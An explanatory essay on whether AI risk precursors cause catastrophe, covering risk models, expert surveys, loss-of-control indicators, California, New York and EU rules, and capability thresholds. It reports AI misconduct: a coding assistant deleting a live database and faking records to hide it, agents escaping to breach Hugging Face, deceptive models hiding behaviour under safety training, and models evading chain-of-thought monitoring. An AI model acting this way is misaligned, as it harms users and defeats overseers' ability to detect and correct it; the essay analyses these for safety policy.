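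A standard Bayesian network can't directly represent a feedback loop, such as attackers and defenders adapting to each other. It also needs many probabilities. A yes-or-no factor that depends directly on three other yes-or-no factors needs a probability for each of their 8 combinations, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024.

The probability of a catastrophe if we observe a precursor is easy to confuse with its probability if someone deliberately brings the precursor about. Bayesian networks can separate the two. Judea Pearl, who formalised these networks, also developed a mathematical method for working out the second probability.

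In an invented industry, half the companies are in a hurry in any given year. Of the hurried companies, 80% carry out a very large training run, compared with 20% of the others. Hurried companies skip checks and large runs produce more capable models, and either can lead to a serious incident. The table gives a company's chance of a serious incident that year.

| | Large run | No large run |
|---|---|---|
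| In a hurry | 10% | 8% |
| Not in a hurry | 4% | 2% |

A large run adds two percentage points to the chance of an incident, whether or not the company is in a hurry. But a company with a large run is probably in a hurry, so an outsider who sees only the run would put the chance of an incident at 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 4% = 8.8%. Without a large run, the chance is 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.2%. Comparing these figures makes large runs appear to almost triple the risk.

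Now suppose that a government orders every company to carry out a large run. This doesn't change which companies are in a hurry, so the chance of an incident is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 4% = 7%. If the government bans large runs instead, the chance is 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 2% = 5%. Pearl writes "do" for a factor that someone has set deliberately:

P(incident | large run) = 8.8%

P(incident | do(large run)) = 7%.

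The ban lowers the share of companies that have an incident in a given year from 6% to 5%, whereas a simple comparison of companies would suggest a drop to 3.2%.

However, these answers depend on which arrows the network contains. If someone had recorded the large runs and the incidents but not which companies were in a hurry, three different networks would fit those records equally well.

| What causes incidents in the network | See a large run | See no large run | Order large runs | Ban large runs |
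|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haste only | 8.8% | 3.2% | 6% | 6% |
| Haste and large runs | 8.8% | 3.2% | 7% | 5% |
| Large runs only | 8.8% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 3.2% |

A ban on large runs prevents almost half of all incidents if large runs are the only cause, and none if haste is the only cause. Better records could help to decide between these networks by showing whether hurried companies with large runs have more incidents than hurried companies without them, but there are no records at all for catastrophes.

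Anyone who draws an arrow from large training runs to catastrophe in a causal network has already assumed that the runs can be a cause. The numbers attached to the arrow set how strong a cause they are, and at present these also have to come mainly from expert opinion. The network shows what follows from the assumption but does not test it. It also makes the assumption visible, so critics can object to a particular arrow instead of the whole conclusion.

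### What 22 experts found wrong with the models

Jackson and colleagues combined their own analysis with discussion from a workshop they held with 22 experts on AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. One of their main criticisms is that most current risk models treat their factors as independent, an assumption they call "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection.

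The error can be large. Suppose that an attack has three stages and that a new AI model is equally likely to be good or bad at such work. The attacker's chance of success at each stage is 90% if the model is good and 10% if it is bad. The average chance at each stage is 50%, so an analyst who assumes the stages are independent gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, for the whole attack. The correct figure is the average of 0.9³ and 0.1³, or 36.5%. The figures differ because the model's unknown quality affects every stage, as the hidden flaw did in the software example.

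These connections are hard to include because their number grows quickly. Five factors form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Estimating how each pair is related might add more uncertainty than it removes. Jackson and colleagues take this as a reason to keep models small.

The workshop also discussed the models' limitations. Each model covers only a few scenarios, so the total may be a lower bound on the risk. Such an estimate is enough to compare safety measures but not to show that an AI system is safe. Most models also describe a single moment, although attackers and defenders keep changing their methods. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, it will also become harder to find attacks carried out without AI to use as a baseline.

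The experts disagreed about using language models to estimate risks. Few human experts understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, so a substitute would be useful. But asking AI systems to estimate the risks of AI systems is somewhat circular, especially if later systems can tell what the estimates are for.

Researchers can't check a whole model of catastrophe against events, but they can check parts of one, for example by comparing its estimate for a laboratory task with the result of a trial like Hong and colleagues'. Another suggestion is to build several models with different assumptions. If the models all rank one safety measure above another, that agreement is useful even if their estimates of the total risk differ. However, it is much less useful if all the models contain the same untested link.

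There is no settled alternative. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, also find that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus.

### When experts rate precursors as outcomes

The Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked a much larger group, 272 experts, about a much wider range of risks. Over three rounds in late 2025, they estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks, first if companies and governments carry on as they are, then if they take practical and cost-effective measures.

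| Risk | Current practices | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Weapons and cyberattacks do damage directly, while dangerous capabilities and competition between developers matter mainly because of what they might lead to. The study gives each its own probability of catastrophe, as if all were outcomes. It defines competitive dynamics as a race that increases the risk of developers releasing unsafe systems. Because that causal link is part of the question, the answers can't be independent evidence for it.

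The risks also overlap. According to the study, an AI system that helps make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If a hurried developer had released that system, the same attack could also count under competitive dynamics. The four figures for current practices add up to 77%, but if the experts had mostly the same catastrophes in mind each time, the chance of at least one could be little more than the highest figure, 21.5%. The study did not collect estimates of this combined probability, and it describes catastrophic outcomes as probably correlated.

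The 21.5% figure also doesn't measure how much dangerous capabilities raise the risk. To measure that, the experts would also have had to estimate the probability of catastrophe without those capabilities. Their estimates assuming practical measures come closest to this comparison, but those measures could affect all the precursors at once, and the study's descriptions of them were deliberately vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

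Caution is also warranted because people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. The study describes its averages as summaries of belief, not real-world frequencies. They show that many specialists take the precursors seriously, but they are much weaker evidence on whether the precursors are causes.

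### Warning signs that needn't be causes

After the Second World War, American intelligence analysts developed lists of signs that might come before an attack, such as troop movements and build-ups of military equipment. An analyst who sees an army moving field hospitals to a border can warn of an invasion even though the hospitals would not cause it.

This method is called indications and warning. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies it to AI. The report defines an indicator as a kind of behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, and an indication as a documented case of that behaviour. This definition of "indicator" is narrower than the meaning in the house-fire example, where the smoke did not contribute to the fire.

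They propose seven indicators: scheming (secretly pursuing goals people did not intend), manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without permission, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, and gradually drifting from safe behaviour. The documented cases determine a warning level, which the next table describes in simplified form.

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
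| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control has broken down, corrective measures don't work and harm is widespread |

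Some of these behaviours could also help cause a loss of control. For example, an AI system that resists being switched off is harder to control. But the behaviour would be just as useful as a warning if it and the loss of control shared a cause, such as a fault in training.

The method still needs a reliable association between the sign and the event. Suppose the chance of a loss of control next year is 1%, and a certain sign appears before 80% of such events but also in 40% of ordinary years. Seeing the sign raises the chance to about 2%. If the sign appeared in almost every ordinary year, seeing it would barely change our estimate. The method doesn't require a causal claim, but nobody can measure the 80% for an event that has never happened.

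The levels are also hard to apply. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database and created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the deletion. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues classify this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. Those three indicators, along with the concealment and harm, fit much of the description of level 4. But they also call the event isolated and quickly contained, which fits level 2. The Hugging Face breach, which happened after they wrote, began in a controlled test, as at level 1, but did real damage to another company. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level.

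Even with a clear level, people deciding how to respond would need more information than the warning provides. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers deliberately trained models to behave deceptively and then gave them safety training. In some cases, this taught the models to recognise tests and hide the unsafe behaviour better. The number of indications could therefore fall while the danger stayed the same.

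## How do laws describe the link between an AI model and a catastrophe?

Legislators have had to describe the link between AI models and catastrophe before anyone could measure it, and they have mostly chosen words weaker than "cause". Their wording determines which dangers developers must plan for and which events they must report.

### California's "materially contribute"

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to mass harm (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws). The harm must come from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys or damages property worth more than $1 billion.

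The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 does not define "materially contribute". The phrase clearly doesn't require the model to be sufficient for the harm, since a model can help make a weapon only if someone wants one. It also doesn't expressly require that the harm would not have happened without the model. A model could therefore materially contribute as one part of a larger set of conditions, as in Mackie's account, provided its part is more than trivial.

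Under the law, the contribution to a catastrophe must come from something the developer does, such as deploying a model. This is less vague than asking whether "capability" or "concentration" causes catastrophe, because a developer either deploys a model or doesn't. Training compute only determines which models the law covers, namely those trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not that number tracks danger.

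The definition has three exclusions. One covers information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of AI models that includes chatbots. A developer can therefore make the substitution argument about a library, but can't escape the definition by showing that a competitor's model would have given the same answer.

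It is less clear what counts as a similar form. If the steps for making a toxin are scattered across forty papers, a model that puts them in order and corrects the user's mistakes offers something the papers don't. The internet was a poor substitute for AI in Zhang and colleagues' trial, so the form can matter a lot.

Another exclusion covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Suppose an attacker designs a poison with a specialised chemistry program and asks a chatbot to tidy up the shopping list. The chatbot's contribution was probably not material. This exclusion adds little, because the definition already requires a material contribution. The remaining exclusion, for lawful activity of the federal government, is unrelated to causation, since a government's use of a model could cause harm as easily as anyone else's.

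The single-incident rule leaves out a thousand separate poisonings that kill one person each. Gradual loss of control also fits the definition badly, because people can become dependent on an AI system without the system evading anyone. The list of actions a model must take for the definition to apply omits helping a small group seize power, the danger most closely tied to concentrated compute.

### How New York's wording changed

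New York's legislature passed a different test in June 2025. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, covered "critical harm", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. A large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model had to have "caused or materially enabled" the harm. The harm also had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

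"Caused or materially enabled" keeps the everyday distinction between causing something and making it possible, but gives it no legal effect, since either was enough. The Act then added a stricter test for harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor", such as a terrorist. That harm counted as the result of the developer's activities only if all three of these conditions held:

- the activities were a "substantial factor" in bringing it about
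- the person's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the activities
- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

The test helped define critical harm but did not give victims a right to sue. The Act prohibited developers from deploying a model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a developer would have had to apply the test to hypothetical attackers before deployment.

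New York soon replaced this version. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, Governor Kathy Hochul approved the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to bring it closer to California's law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the text she first proposed was nearly identical to SB 53. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

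The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the June 2025 article and adopts California's definition, including the phrase "materially contribute", the threshold of more than 50 people and all three exclusions. It drops the test for intervening human actors and the ban on deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk. It keeps a provision that lets a developer argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm.

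New York's causal wording became broader, while the duties attached to it became weaker. A terrorist attack no longer has to pass a separate three-part test to count. A developer that identifies a catastrophic risk now mainly has to describe how it manages that risk, whereas the earlier text could have stopped it from deploying the model. Illinois has since adopted a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to those of California and New York.

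### Three legal tests and one epidemic

New York's discarded test drew on ideas that American courts use in ordinary injury cases. These ideas are easier to compare when applied to the hypothetical group that started an epidemic with an AI model's help and would have given up without it.

Under the but-for test, conduct is a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The developer's release of the model passes this test here. In a civil case, the person suing normally has to show that this is more likely than not, which is difficult when the cause is weak. Suppose that about 30% of successful attacks needed the model, the share that Hong and colleagues' estimate implied for laboratory tasks. Every victim with no other evidence would lose, because 30% is less than half, even though the model would have caused almost a third of the attacks.

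Courts developed the substantial-factor test partly for cases in which the but-for test gives an absurd result. If two fires merge and burn down a house, and either would have been enough, the but-for test implies that neither caused the loss. Asking whether each fire was a substantial factor avoids this result. Courts have also used the substantial-factor test to dismiss trivial contributions, and they disagree about when it can replace the but-for test.

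The two tests can give different answers when the group had an alternative to the model. The table shows the likely answers, with the but-for test read strictly. It also shows whether SB 53's exclusion for public information would apply.

| Question | No alternative | A rival's model would have given the same help | A public manual would have given the same help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the release pass the but-for test? | Yes | No | No |
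| Was it a substantial factor? | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| Does SB 53 exclude the risk? | No | No | Probably |

Under the doctrine of intervening acts, another person's later, deliberate crime can break the chain of responsibility between the defendant's conduct and the harm, an idea close to Hart and Honoré's view of free human acts. But courts often make an exception when the crime was foreseeable, so a shopkeeper who sells matches to a known arsonist is in a weaker legal position than one who sells them to a stranger.

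Under New York's discarded test, much would have depended on the word "probable". Any given user of an AI model is extremely unlikely to start an epidemic with it, but the risk adds up across users. Suppose a model has 100 million users and each has a 1 in 50 million chance of using it to start an epidemic (the figures are invented). The expected number of epidemics is then two, and the chance of at least one is about 86%. An epidemic would be a probable consequence of releasing the model, but not of serving any particular customer. The text referred to the developer's "activities", which fits the reading that counts all users together, but no court ever ruled on the question.

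The epidemic would also have had to be reasonably preventable. A developer that released the model without any filter for dangerous biology requests would find this hard to dispute if its competitors already used such filters. A developer with a good filter would have a better defence if the group had got past the filter by splitting the work into innocent-looking questions. The model's help made the same difference to the epidemic in both cases, but the developer's responsibility differs.

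### The EU's list of risk sources

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, has the weakest causal wording. Its Safety and Security Chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, defines a systemic risk source as a factor that "alone or in combination with other factors might give rise to systemic risk". A factor qualifies if it could be part of some combination that leads to harm, even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient and is unlikely to matter.

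An appendix lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other sources. The lists are explicitly not exhaustive. The capabilities include offensive hacking, evading human oversight and automating AI research. The propensities include "lawlessness", collusion with other AI systems and resistance to having goals changed. The last group covers much more than what a model's surroundings let it do. It includes the level of human oversight, the number of users, and the "number, capacity, and motivation" of people who might misuse the model.

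The list therefore includes both an attacker's motive and a model's knowledge of biology as sources of risk, without specifying which is the real cause. This suits the list's purpose, which is to stop companies from overlooking something. But it doesn't help rank the sources, and almost anything could qualify as one.

The Code's list of sources leaves out two of the precursors, training compute and concentration of power. The Code mentions training compute elsewhere as one possible trigger for extra tests, which is how someone would use an indicator. It gives concentration of power as an example of a risk, treating it as a possible harm rather than something that leads to one.

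The Code again gives capabilities special status when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For that decision, the company should generally define risk tiers based on capabilities, and it may also include propensities. A model that became less obedient but no more capable could stay in the same tier, although the company would still have to consider the change when it reassessed the risk.

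### Reports that don't wait for proof

Under all of these texts, a developer's main duties apply without proof that AI has caused a catastrophe. In California, a company must publish a framework if it has trained a model above the compute threshold and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The company would have to publish it even if all its models were harmless.

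To win a penalty, New York's attorney general would similarly have to prove a violation but not any resulting harm. Violations include failing to publish a required document, report an incident or follow the company's own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the June 2025 version, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

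Reporting duties contain causal language. In both California and New York, a "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control "causing death or bodily injury" and harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. But the standard of proof can be low. In New York, a developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred or learning enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has. California allows 15 days from discovery.

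The EU Code is more explicit. Companies must report a serious incident if their model directly or indirectly led to it, or if they "suspect with reasonable likelihood" that it did. They have two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The harder work of explaining the cause comes later, in a final report. This must include a root cause analysis that describes all the factors that contributed to the model's harmful outputs, not just one. The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies less reason to wait until they are certain.

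Some incidents are reportable even if nobody is harmed. In California and New York, these include a model using deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". New York's June 2025 version was much wider. It covered models acting without a user's request, unauthorised use, critical failures of controls, and theft or escape of model weights, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm".

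Such events can demonstrate a higher risk in two ways. The theft of a model's weights creates new risk because more people can then misuse the model, while a model's deception may only reveal a risk that already existed. The laws treat both as reasons to report, and none specifies how to measure the increase.

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies don't have to report each near miss separately, but a near miss can oblige a company to update its risk assessment. Data about near misses also belongs in a serious incident report if they seem connected to the incident.

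These definitions would treat the breach of Hugging Face differently. It caused no known deaths or injuries, and no known losses near $1 billion, so under California's definition it would probably count only if the agents' escape amounted to deceiving OpenAI in a way that demonstrated a materially higher risk. New York's June 2025 wording would have fitted the breach more easily, because OpenAI's technical controls had failed badly. Under the EU Code, the attack looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which OpenAI would have to report within five days if the duty extends to models under test. But the five days start only when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so a company that monitors its agents badly can report long after an attack and still meet the deadline.

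Victims who seek compensation have to prove causation. New York's law gives them no new right to sue but leaves their existing rights intact. After an epidemic like the hypothetical one, they would have to sue under ordinary injury law, and the developer could argue that the people who released the pathogen were responsible.

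## Must a precursor be a cause before it is worth acting on?

A company or government deciding whether to restrict a model only needs to judge whether the restriction would lower the risk by enough to outweigh its downsides. It doesn't have to show that the precursor is "the" cause, as a court might have to after an epidemic.

Removing a precondition can prevent harm as surely as removing a trigger. OpenAI's agents, for example, could not have attacked Hugging Face without a route to the internet. To justify removing a precondition, we need evidence that the pathway to harm depends on it, which is often easier to get than a measurement of how much it changes the frequency of harm.

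Suppressing an indicator is worse than useless. If someone vents the smoke from a burning house, the fire continues and the neighbour no longer sees a reason to call for help. Something similar could happen with chain-of-thought monitoring, which checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, lists more of this monitoring among the company's new safeguards. Suppose a developer finds a model writing about how to cheat and trains it to stop writing such things. If the training changes only what the model writes, the model will cheat as often as before, but the monitoring will no longer detect it.

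The proposed action also has to be specific. "Reduce compute concentration" is too vague for anyone to have evidence that it works.

### Weak causes can matter most

Epidemiologists use the attributable fraction to estimate how much of a harm would disappear if nobody were exposed to a given factor. Let q be the share of cases at risk that have the factor, and let RR be the relative risk, meaning the risk with the factor divided by the risk without it. If the risk without the factor is p0, the average risk is

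p0 × [1 + q(RR − 1)].

Removing the factor would bring every case down to p0. The fraction of the harm that this prevents is

q(RR − 1) / (1 + q(RR − 1)).

As an invented example, suppose 100 of 100,000 would-be attackers would succeed without AI. In one scenario, 90% of the attackers use an ordinary chatbot that raises their chance of success by a fifth. In another, 1% have a stolen specialist model that multiplies their chance by ten.

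| Factor | q | RR | Successful attacks | Fraction of all harm due to the factor | Fraction of its users' successes that needed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 0.9 | 1.2 | 118 | 15% | 17% |
| Stolen specialist model | 0.01 | 10 | 109 | 8% | 90% |

An investigator would be right to blame the stolen model for a single attack by one of its users, but probably wrong to blame the chatbot for a single attack by a chatbot user. Yet the chatbot causes twice as many extra attacks overall, because so many more attackers use it.

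The chatbot's 18 extra attacks are spread over 90,000 users, while the stolen model's 9 come from only 1,000. Taking the stolen model away from one user therefore prevents 45 times as much harm as taking the chatbot away from one user. Police would do better to pursue people with the stolen model, even though the chatbot adds more attacks in total. The chatbot is worth tackling only with a measure that reaches nearly everyone at once, such as a filter that all the leading developers install.

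The formula relies on the strong assumption that RR is a causal effect, which requires that people with and without the factor would otherwise face the same risk. If skilled attackers are more likely to use AI, the formula attributes the effect of their skill to AI. Another strong assumption is that removing the factor changes nothing else, which is false if attackers switch to another model.

It is also easy to use the wrong value for q, because the formula needs the share of all attackers who have the factor, but investigators mostly see successful attacks. In the second scenario, about 9% of successful attackers used the stolen model, compared with 1% of all attackers. Using 9% would give an attributable fraction of 45% instead of 8%.

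Removing any one necessary factor prevents the whole attack, so the attributable fractions for different factors can add up to more than 100%. If the fraction for AI were 15%, the fractions for the other factors could total more than 85%.

Nobody knows q or RR for catastrophic attacks, so the formula can't produce a real estimate. It does show that if almost every attacker gets help from AI, the small size of that help is a poor reason for inaction.

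### When is a safeguard worth its cost?

Suppose a certain kind of AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and would do $100 billion of damage. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year. A safeguard that targets one precursor costs $100 million a year, so it is worth having if

0.01 × $100 billion × r > $100 million,

where r is the fraction of the risk that the safeguard removes. It therefore has to remove more than 10%. If the precursor accounts for 15% of the risk and the safeguard eliminates it completely, the safeguard saves $150 million a year and is worth the money. If the precursor accounts for only 8%, or the safeguard is only half effective against the 15%, it isn't. And if the precursor is just an indicator, the whole $100 million is wasted.

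In practice, people are unsure whether the precursor is a cause. Suppose the safeguard removes 30% of the risk if the precursor is a cause and none if it isn't. A cheaper safeguard costs $20 million and removes 10% or none, on the same condition. The table shows each safeguard's expected savings minus its cost, in millions of dollars a year.

| Probability that the precursor is a cause | Full safeguard | Cheaper safeguard | Best choice |
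|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −70 | −10 | Neither |
| 30% | −10 | +10 | Cheaper safeguard |
| 50% | +50 | +30 | Full safeguard |

If there is a 30% chance that the precursor is a cause, it probably isn't one, but the cheaper safeguard is still worth buying. The full safeguard starts to pay for itself when that chance reaches one in three, or one in thirty if the damage would be $1 trillion instead of $100 billion.

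This reasoning can go too far. If the imagined damage is large enough, it seems to justify any safeguard, even when the probability of causation is tiny. But safeguards can also do harm. A filter that blocks dangerous biology questions might delay a vaccine, and if there is a small chance that the delay would be catastrophic, the same reasoning counts against the filter. Deciding whether to use it therefore requires some evidence about which effect is more likely, not just an estimate of how bad each could be.

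Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to safety decisions under great uncertainty, partly because nobody can price some of the harms. They mention robust decision making as one alternative. Planners use it for climate and disaster risks, comparing options across many plausible futures instead of relying on one set of probabilities. The cheaper safeguard does well by this standard because it never loses more than $20 million a year. However, Ziosi and colleagues warn that such methods are largely untested for advanced AI.

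### Thresholds for capability and thresholds for risk

AI companies mostly avoid these calculations by using capability thresholds, which are capability levels at which they consider extra safety measures necessary. Ziosi and colleagues find that some developers use them as tripwires for stopping development or release, while others use them as ladders, with stricter safeguards at each level. To set a threshold, a company needs only to identify a plausible pathway from the capability to serious harm and doesn't have to estimate how likely the harm is.

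This makes the thresholds usable, but Ziosi and colleagues object that they capture the possibility of harm and often neglect its context, such as who might want to attack. That makes it hard to justify one safeguard over another. The thresholds can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) discusses one company's policy of leaving experts to deliberate and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, on the grounds that no fixed set of measurements can currently show this. The paper recommends that the company publish the tests and cut-offs it uses, even if they are overcautious. That seems right, since it is hard to hold a company to a threshold that only insiders can apply.

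In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider a more direct standard, a risk threshold, which defines how much risk is too much. Other industries already have them. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of American aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

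A risk threshold for AI might limit how much a model raises the probability that criminals do a certain amount of damage. This is closer to what people care about than a test score, but it requires more causal knowledge, because someone has to estimate what the criminals would have done without the model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung therefore regard risk thresholds as more principled but harder to apply reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and for now base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

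Suppose a regulator will tolerate 0.001 more successful attacks a year, and five serious attempts are expected each year. A model may then raise the chance that an attempt succeeds by at most 0.0002. The company asks experts which test score corresponds to an increase of that size and makes that score its capability threshold. If there are actually fifty attempts a year, a model just below the threshold could add ten times as much risk as the regulator meant to allow.

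A safety margin would leave room for such mistakes. The EU's Code of Practice requires one, to allow for abilities that tests miss, improvements made after testing, and safeguards that people get around. Ziosi and colleagues report that companies often fail to include one.

### Do the warning signs come first?

Capability thresholds are most useful if a model shows warning signs before it becomes dangerous. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) proposes standard tests for "precursory capabilities", the smaller components a model needs before it can do something more dangerous. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* takes the idea from the event trees that nuclear engineers use and illustrates it with the steps a thief must complete to empty a vault.

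If a component is necessary, the dangerous capability can't appear without it. But the two could appear at the same time, or the component could turn out to be unnecessary, just as a thief who knows the combination to a safe doesn't need a locksmith's skills.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that developers can't count on detecting a precursor capability before the dangerous one appears, because the gap between them may be shorter than the time between tests. If a developer tests every three months and the gap lasts two months, there is a one in three chance that no test falls within it. A common cause, such as a better training method, could also produce both capabilities at once. Both researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the most advanced AI development,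 but their argument doesn't depend on that view.

Tests can also miss a capability that a model already has. Barnett and Thiergart describe a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a certain kind. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a harmful capability.

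There is some experimental evidence that precursors can give advance warning. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained small language models on an artificial language and watched for induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in a text. Its known precursor is a part of the network that attends to the previous word or symbol. In 30 training runs that differed only in their random starting points, the precursor always came first, typically by 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run. Runs that formed the precursor early also developed the ability early.

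The model's training error predicted the order of the runs equally well, but typically gave only 50 steps of warning. An indicator can therefore be closely tied to an event and still come too late to be useful.

Howe also trained ten models on text without repetition, so that they could not learn induction. The precursor never formed, so there were no false alarms. Then Howe changed the language so that attending to the previous symbol was useful for another reason. In ten new runs where induction was impossible, the precursor appeared every time and raised a false alarm. Also requiring an early improvement in the model's behaviour eliminated the false alarms.

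Howe's single-author preprint studies very small models and a harmless ability whose precursor was already known, and Howe does not claim that the method works for the most advanced models. But the false alarms point to a problem that probably affects those models too. Programming skill is a precursor of hacking skill, and developers train every leading model to program because customers want it. An alarm triggered by programming skill alone would therefore go off constantly.

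### Acting on "cannot rule out"

If tests can't prove that a model is safe, a company may have to act before it knows whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI did this in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" capability in biology without definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

OpenAI followed the same approach with a more serious threshold in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model meets this threshold if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance. OpenAI stressed that the assessment was preliminary, but it paused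 the activities involving Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements.

OpenAI acted on evidence short of proof, namely Astra's strong performance in early tests. A rule based on "cannot rule out" needs a trigger like this. Otherwise it would apply to every model, since nobody can fully rule out a hidden capability.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded on 1 September, after further tests, that the model did meet the Critical threshold. By its own assessment, then, the precaution was not a false alarm, though OpenAI was judging its own model by its own standard. The finding also confirms only that Astra had the capability, not that the pause prevented any harm.

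The precautions took substantial time and compute. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) meant to prepare models for release, and put on hold its largest planned run of such training and many research projects involving Astra or cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring requires about 20% extra compute. OpenAI also made the changes because of the Hugging Face breach, in which Astra played no part, so uncertainty about Astra accounts for only some of the lost time and extra compute.

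Would such precautions be worthwhile if most alarms were false? Suppose that 5 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and that releasing a dangerous one without extra safeguards leads to an expected loss of $2 billion. A preliminary test flags 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. Per 100 models, it produces an average of 4.5 true alarms and 19 false ones, so about four in five alarms are false.

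If every alarm leads to a $200 million pause that removes the danger, the 23.5 pauses cost $4.7 billion and prevent $9 billion in losses, so the policy is worthwhile even though most of the pauses turn out to be unnecessary. If each pause costs $400 million, the total is $9.4 billion and the policy is not worthwhile. A test with the same error rates can therefore justify a short pause but not a long one.

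People also learn to ignore alarms that are often false, which this calculation leaves out. Two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's staff had investigated an alert about its agents and decided not to stop the run. Nobody has shown that earlier false alarms influenced that decision, but a monitor that interrupts harmless work every day makes such decisions more likely. One remedy, based on Howe's second sign, is to require more evidence for the most disruptive responses while keeping the less disruptive ones easy to trigger.

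### Defences that don't depend on the cause

All these policies try to identify dangerous models in time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that this should be the main strategy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, whatever AI can eventually do. They expect limits on who can have powerful AI to become harder to enforce as the technology gets cheaper. They also think such limits would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few companies, so a single failure could do more damage.

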